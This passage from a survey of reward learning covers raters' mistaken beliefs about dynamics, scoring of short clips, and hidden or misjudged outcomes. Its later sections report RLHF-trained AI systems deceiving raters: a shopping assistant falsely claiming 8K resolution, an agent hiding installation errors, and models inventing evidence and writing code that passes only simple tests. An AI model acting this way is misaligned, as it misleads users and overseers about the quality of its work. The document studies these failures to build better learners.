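Gong and Zhang assume that the owner imagines what an ideal robot would do, given the owner's beliefs, and rates the real robot by how closely it matches. The expected rating is the maximum rating multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the imagined robot would take each action. A robot whose two actions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has an expected rating of $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$ of the maximum. This rule, together with priors over the reward weights and the believed dynamics, lets the learner estimate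 both.

Gong and Zhang tested their method with simulated raters who thought that the robot's up and down actions were reversed, or that all four actions were rotated. In a user study, a coffee-carrying robot's appearance misled people about what it could do. Gong and Zhang report that their method recovered the true preferences, while methods that assumed correct beliefs could infer the exact opposite.

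When a rater may believe the controls are reversed, the learner has little evidence to distinguish that belief from a different goal. One rater might want the robot in the top right corner and think up and down are reversed, while another wants it in the bottom right corner and understands the controls. From most squares, both expect the robot to press "down" or "right". Their expectations differ mainly in the top and bottom rows. In the top row, the first rater thinks the robot only needs to go right, while the second thinks it still has to go down. A learner that rarely sees the robot in those rows would have to rely on its priors to tell the raters apart.

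Research on brains and animal behaviour uses narrower assumptions. According to Wei and colleagues, Kwon and colleagues (2020) use a version of *inverse rational control* that trains a program to act well in every member of a known family of environments, then uses the program to work out which member the subject seems to believe in. The subject's belief must belong to that family, and Wei and colleagues object that the family is often unknown. Golub and colleagues (2013) inferred the beliefs of people or animals controlling a device through a brain-machine interface. According to Reddy and colleagues, this method assumes linear dynamics, a quadratic reward and a delay before the subject sees the result of each command.

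### Changing the world, or asking

A learner could also watch the same person in different environments. If the person's beliefs about the dynamics are correct, demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can identify the reward, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies how to choose which dynamics to use. This result doesn't carry over to people with mistaken beliefs, because each new environment adds another belief that the learner has to infer.

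A person's believed dynamics can be recovered from behaviour if the learner knows what form the person's bias takes. For example, the illusion of control that Chan and colleagues simulated leaves even odds unchanged whatever its power $n$, so the traveller's belief is correct on a path that succeeds half the time. The learner can infer the goal's value from choices on that path, then use that value and the choices on the path with a 0.7 chance of success to work out that $n$ is about 3.5.

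The simplest alternative is to ask people what they expect. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, did this in a randomised trial with 211 participants, most of them students. Participants planned routes for a cartoon elf to reach a cookie without falling down a hole. The researchers told some of them that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the edges. Everyone then rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge. After that, they compared pairs of routes, corrected routes and placed obstacles to interrupt them. They never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn from the results.

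The instructions changed what people believed about slipping, and those beliefs predicted their feedback. This held for all three kinds of feedback, on both grass and ice maps. Earlier work, including a 2021 paper by Viano and colleagues that Shaheen and colleagues cite, had linked mismatched dynamics to worse performance in standard methods. But this trial tested whether people's feedback depends on their beliefs.

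The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so any difference in feedback between the groups can be attributed to the instructions. The evidence that the instructions worked by changing people's beliefs is weaker, because a warning about dangerous edges may also have sounded like advice to avoid them. The researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground without telling anyone which route to choose.

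The researchers didn't infer any rewards in the trial, but their question about slipping took participants little effort and measured their beliefs directly. A learner could use such an answer as its prior in place of the real dynamics. If the traveller says they expect to reach the goal 95 times in 100, the learner can divide 1.14 by 0.95 and recover the true value of 1.2, as long as the traveller acts on the odds they report.

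## What errors remain when people compare two displayed options?

A learner could show the traveller two finished trips and ask which was better, instead of asking what odds they expect. This fixes both the options and their outcomes. Real queries often fail to do this because clips stop early, logs leave things out, people skim long answers, and the questions someone receives can depend on what they like.

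### Clips that stop early

People can't compare endless recordings, so they usually compare short clips. Inferring rewards from these comparisons requires an assumption about how a person scores a clip. Most methods assume people use *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside the clip, which ignores whatever would have happened next.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips for which partial return seems to predict the wrong preference. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no collision, but most people would probably prefer the second.

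Two other models let the person look ahead. *Cumulative advantage* adds up how much worse each action was than the best one available, so a perfect clip scores zero and any other clip scores less. Knox and colleagues call the negative of this score "regret", which is not the regret that earlier experiments used to measure a learner's losses. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose the *bootstrapped return*, which adds the person's estimate of what will follow from the last state. For a clip that ends in state $s_T$, the three scores are

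$$\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t) \qquad\quad \sum_{t} \bigl[Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)\bigr] \qquad\quad \sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

where $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are the values of actions and states if the robot acts as well as possible from then on. Each score can take the place of $r(\xi)$ in the Boltzmann formula.

A simplified version of Marklund and Van Roy's example shows how the scores differ. A corridor has nine squares. The treasure on square 9 gives a reward of 10, and each step gives a reward of −1. The robot starts on square 2. Clip A shows it taking one step left, and clip B shows it taking two steps right. Some people wrongly believe that the corridor wraps around, so that stepping left from square 1 leads to square 9.

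| How the person scores a clip | Clip A | Clip B | Preferred clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | A |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | −2 | 0 | B |
| Bootstrapped return, correct beliefs | 1 | 3 | B |
| Cumulative advantage, believes it wraps | 0 | −4 | A |
| Bootstrapped return, believes it wraps | 8 | 4 | A |

In the third row, for example, a robot on square 4 needs five more steps, so $V$ is 10 − 5 = 5 and clip B scores −2 + 5 = 3. Everyone who looks ahead wants the treasure, but they disagree about the clips because they have different beliefs about the corridor. If a learner assumes that the person knows the corridor has a wall, it can explain a preference for clip A only by wrongly inferring a reward at the left end.

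The two forward-looking scores give the same margins here. They differ when a clip shows something the person thought was impossible. Suppose the robot starts on square 1 in two clips. In the first, it steps left four times, hitting the wall each time. In the second, it steps right, left, right and left. Both clips cost 4 and end on square 1, so a person who believes in wrapping and uses the bootstrapped return scores both at −4 + 9 = 5. If that person uses cumulative advantage instead, they judge each step by the result they expected rather than what happened. They think stepping left is the best move from square 1, so they give the first clip 0 and the second −4.

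Marklund and Van Roy worked out which learners would infer an acceptable reward from unlimited comparisons, for each way people might score clips. They assumed a learner has access to the real dynamics wherever it needs them.

| How the person scores clips | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
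| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | Not always | Not always | Not always |
| Bootstrapped return, any beliefs | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The bootstrapped learner does well because it treats $r$ and $V$ as separate unknowns. It can infer that the person thinks square 1 is close to the treasure without inferring that they want the robot there.

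The second row is relevant to a question raised in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) about what happens when a learner assumes people score options by partial return but they really score them by advantage. If people's beliefs are correct, the mistake is harmless, because advantages rank policies in the same order as the true reward. If their beliefs are false, the learner does what would be best in the world they imagine, so the robot in the corridor keeps walking into the wall.

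Marklund and Van Roy's proof for the bootstrapped learner assumes that the person imagines every clip continuing under the same policy and dynamics, and that the clip has no lasting effect on that future. The inferred reward may also differ from the true one by a constant. This difference is harmless if tasks never end, but Knox and colleagues show that it matters in tasks that can end. For example, if a robot receives a reward of -1 for each step before it reaches a goal, adding 2 to each step's reward makes it avoid the goal forever.

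In a simulation on a 5 by 5 grid, two people wanted the robot in the same corner, but one of them believed that the grid wrapped around. The bootstrapped learner recovered the shared reward from either person's answers. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short clips to bring the typical error down to 0.1, where the goal has a reward of 1 and everything else 0. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same state, because $V(s_T)$ then cancels out. Matching the final states doesn't work for someone who judges decisions by their expected results, since the two clips with the wall also ended on the same square.

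Knox and colleagues studied how people score clips, using 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had learned the rules of a delivery game. Cumulative advantage predicted the answers better than partial return, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing would give 0.69. These losses mean the models gave the observed answers a typical probability of about 57 and 54 percent. People evidently look past the end of a clip, but neither model predicts their answers very well. The game had no randomness and the participants knew its rules, so the study can't show whether people judge decisions or outcomes when their beliefs are false.

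A designer could also try to change how people score clips. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught some participants to use partial return and others to use cumulative advantage. Each group moved towards the model it learned. When participants switched to a different game, only the partial return training still had an effect. The researchers suspect that the cumulative advantage training had tired people out. Rewording the question helped only for some models in some settings. Partial return ignores what happens after a clip, so training people to use it would keep their false beliefs about the future out of their answers. However, a learner did comparatively poorly with answers from the group trained this way, even in the original game.

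Comparing complete recordings requires no forecast, but answers without mistakes don't reveal how much better one outcome is than another. A traveller who always picks the better of two finished trips will rank reaching the goal above stopping at the waypoint, and stopping above getting nothing. The ranking is the same whether the goal is worth 1.2 or 1.5, but with a 0.7 chance of success, the journey is worthwhile only if the goal is worth more than 1.43. Knox and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Noisy answers help because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. With $\beta = 10$, the traveller would choose the goal over the waypoint 88 percent of the time if it were worth 1.2, and more than 99 percent of the time if it were worth 1.5.

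### Advice judged before anyone acts on it

Developers train many chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare or rate responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the chatbot learns to score well on that model. The value of advice often depends on what happens after the conversation, so even a rater who sees the whole conversation has to predict the outcome. The chatbot can influence that prediction.

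Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used RLHF to train a shopping assistant that knew product features its customers didn't. As training went on, satisfaction ratings rose while customers' real benefit fell. The assistant learned, for instance, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. The paper's remedy is to simulate the purchase and show its outcome before asking for a judgment.

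They then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people. Ratings are out of 5, and the benefit ranges from −1 for buying an unsuitable product to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

| Training method | Rating right after the conversation | Rating after learning the outcome | Average benefit | Regretted purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| With simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

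The ratings right after the conversation were almost identical, so they didn't show which assistant was better. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because the assistant gains nothing by distorting the simulator's predictions if the simulator never sees the conversation. But a language model played the customers during training, and the outcome was unusually easy to simulate, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate methods.

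### Events that the rater cannot see

A run can be over and still be partly hidden from the person who judges it, the *rater*. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees observations $o$ instead of the full sequence of states $s$. The rater forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about what happened and compares the average total reward that each set of observations suggests:

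$$P(o \succ o') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta[\bar G(o) - \bar G(o')]}}, \qquad \bar G(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

Here $G(s)$ is the true total reward of a sequence $s$. The expression is again the two-option Boltzmann formula. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the rater's belief is the grounding function.

A learner that assumes the rater saw everything will treat $\bar G$ as the true reward and train a policy to look good rather than be good. Lang and colleagues define two resulting failures, both relative to the truly optimal policy. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better and the rater overestimates it by more. In *overjustification*, the policy gives up true reward to make a good impression, so it is worse but the rater underestimates it by less.

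They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best without being best must show at least one of the two. The reason is short. Let $J$ be a policy's true average reward, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its apparent one, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

The learned policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the truly best policy but a lower $J$. Its $E^+ - E^-$ must therefore be larger, so it has a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$, or both.

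In the main example, an assistant has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and can then try to install a second package. Success raises the total to 11, and failure lowers it to −4. If the assistant suppresses error messages, a failure is hidden and the total is −5. The log of a hidden failure looks exactly like the log of an assistant that stopped after the driver. The rater's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see that log.

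| What the assistant does next | True average (50% success) | Apparent average (suspicion 0.5) | True average (10% success) | Apparent average (suspicion 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If installing a package has a 50 percent chance of success, the assistant should install it and show any errors. But the rater values the ambiguous log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is higher than the −4 for a visible failure, so the assistant learns to hide errors (deceptive inflation). If the chance of success is only 10 percent, the assistant should stop. But a very suspicious rater would assume that an assistant that stopped was hiding a failure, so to have something to show, the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail (overjustification).

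Lang and colleagues also consider a learner that knows the rater's beliefs exactly. It still couldn't distinguish two reward functions that give every set of observations the same average reward under those beliefs. In the example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. The learner can therefore infer only a weighted average of the rewards for these two cases from the rater's answers, as in the earlier example where a person believed the odds were 51 to 49.

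In simulations, a learner that knew the rater's beliefs chose the best policy in three of four settings where an ordinary learner did not. In the setting with a 50 percent chance of success, it still hid errors. Lang and colleagues attribute its correct choice in the setting with a 10 percent chance to luck, because the rater's answers left the reward ambiguous there too. The answers determined the reward in the other two settings, and the researchers prove that in such settings a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

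### Options that people see but misjudge

A rater may not read or understand all of an answer, even when the complete answer is on the screen. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave 35 people three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question based on a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Another 10 people had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

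RLHF training raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward model, but hardly improved correctness. With a reward model built for the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. The models learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. The raters wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests.

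These raters judged single answers, and the study doesn't separate the effects of too little time from those of too little skill. Comparing two answers could make some errors easier to spot, for instance when the answers contradict each other, but it also gives the rater twice as much to read.

How raters choose when they haven't read both answers matters more than how often they fail to read them. Suppose one answer is better by 1 and $\beta = 2$, so a rater who reads both picks the better one 88 percent of the time. If the rater reads only half the pairs and guesses at random on the rest, they pick the better answer 69 percent of the time. The learner then underestimates the difference but correctly infers which answer is better. If the rater instead picks the longer answer whenever they haven't read both, they pick a better but shorter answer only 44 percent of the time, and the learner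 infers the opposite preference. Wen and colleagues cite a related case from Singhal and colleagues (2023), in which a model trained on votes from a question-and-answer site learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

Gaze records like those Chang and colleagues collected can't show whether a rater understood an answer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) addresses understanding by modelling which features a rater believes an option has. This is more realistic than assuming that a rater assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events.

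One example is a rater who can see all of a piece of code but doesn't notice its security flaw. If the rater never recognises a flaw in any code they see, their answers contain no information about how much they mind flaws, and the learner could even infer that the rater likes flaws. Adding one piece of code with a flaw that the rater does notice can solve the problem, as long as the learner knows which flaws the rater missed.

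Suppose working code is worth 2 to a rater and a flaw reduces its value by 5. The rater would score a program with an obvious flaw at −3 and one with a flaw they missed at 2. A learner with a record of which flaw the rater missed can recover the reduction of 5 by subtracting the first score from the second. If the rater notices only one flaw in ten, the average score for flawed programs is 1.5, so a learner that treats every flaw as noticed would estimate the reduction at only 0.5.

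Nobody has a full list of the features a rater thinks in. Lang and Forré prove that the learner can use a different belief model if it *covers* the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of true rewards and ratings that the true model allows. The rater's answers must also leave no ambiguity under the covering model. A covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so a designer who adds features to be safe may need more varied questions to determine the reward. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI system, but they leave the experiments to future work.

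### Questions that depend on who answers them

Even when everyone sees and understands both options, a learner that combines answers from many people can be misled if people's preferences affect which questions they receive. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, illustrate this with a population that is one quarter cat people and three quarters dog people. When offered a cat or a dog, each person picks their favourite three quarters of the time, so dogs should win 5/8 of the time across the whole population.

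Some people choose between a cat and a dog, and others are also offered a fish, which nobody picks. Cat people get the question without the fish three quarters of the time, and dog people get it one quarter of the time. Cat people and dog people each make up half of those who answer that question, and half of the answers are for the dog. Among people who are offered the fish, 90 percent are dog people, and 70 percent choose the dog. The fish therefore appears to make dogs more attractive, though it doesn't affect anyone's choice. The learner has the correct set of options for each person, so its error comes entirely from who received which question.

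In a survey of how people in San Francisco travel to work, 72 percent of those who couldn't cycle drove alone, compared with 83 percent of those who could. If the two groups had the same mix of preferences, the option to cycle could make driving more popular only by changing how people felt about driving. Tomlinson and colleagues found that a model in which options affect each other's appeal fitted the data significantly better than a simple model. That advantage disappeared once both models included information about the travellers, which suggests that the two groups simply had different preferences.

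Random assignment solves the problem because, if everyone has the same chance of receiving each question, the pooled answers to a question match the population average. That average may still describe no individual, as with the cat and dog people. The people whose answers reach the learner must also be a random sample, which they won't be if cat people skip certain questions more often than dog people do.

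Public chatbot comparisons don't fully meet this condition. On Chatbot Arena, which Wen and colleagues used as a source of training data, users compare two models' responses to prompts they write themselves, so they decide what the responses are about even if the site picks the models at random. If people who ask about programming prefer shorter answers than other users do, a reward model could learn that programming answers should be short for everyone.

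If random assignment isn't possible, a researcher can weight each answer by one divided by the chance that this person would receive this question. In the example without the fish, each cat person counts 4/3 times and each dog person 4 times, which restores the correct figure of 5/8. The researcher has to know enough about people to estimate those chances, and everyone needs some chance of receiving each question. The researcher can also include people's characteristics in the preference model, which works if those characteristics capture how their preferences differ.

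A learner that works with one person doesn't have this problem, as long as that person's preferences stay the same. It can choose each question based on earlier answers, as Bıyık and colleagues' method does, because the formula already accounts for the displayed pair. But the selection of pairs can matter even for one person if the learner has the wrong scoring model. Marklund and Van Roy describe a learner that assumes partial return and keeps seeing a worse action paired with a better final state. With enough of these pairs, it infers that the worse action is better.

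### When a query keeps its advantage

With a demonstration, the learner has to infer which options the person considered and what they expected their actions to do. Asking a person to compare two clips avoids this if both clips are complete, the rater can see everything that affects the reward, and the rater watches and understands both. If the learner pools answers from people with different preferences, it must also choose the pairs independently of those preferences or correct for how it chose them.

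The first three conditions have exceptions. Clips can stop early if both end in the same state and the rater judges what happened, not what they expected. Hidden events and missed flaws do less harm if the learner knows what the rater believed and the other questions are varied enough to provide the missing information. Outside these cases, the learner has to estimate what the rater noticed and believed, as it would for a demonstration.
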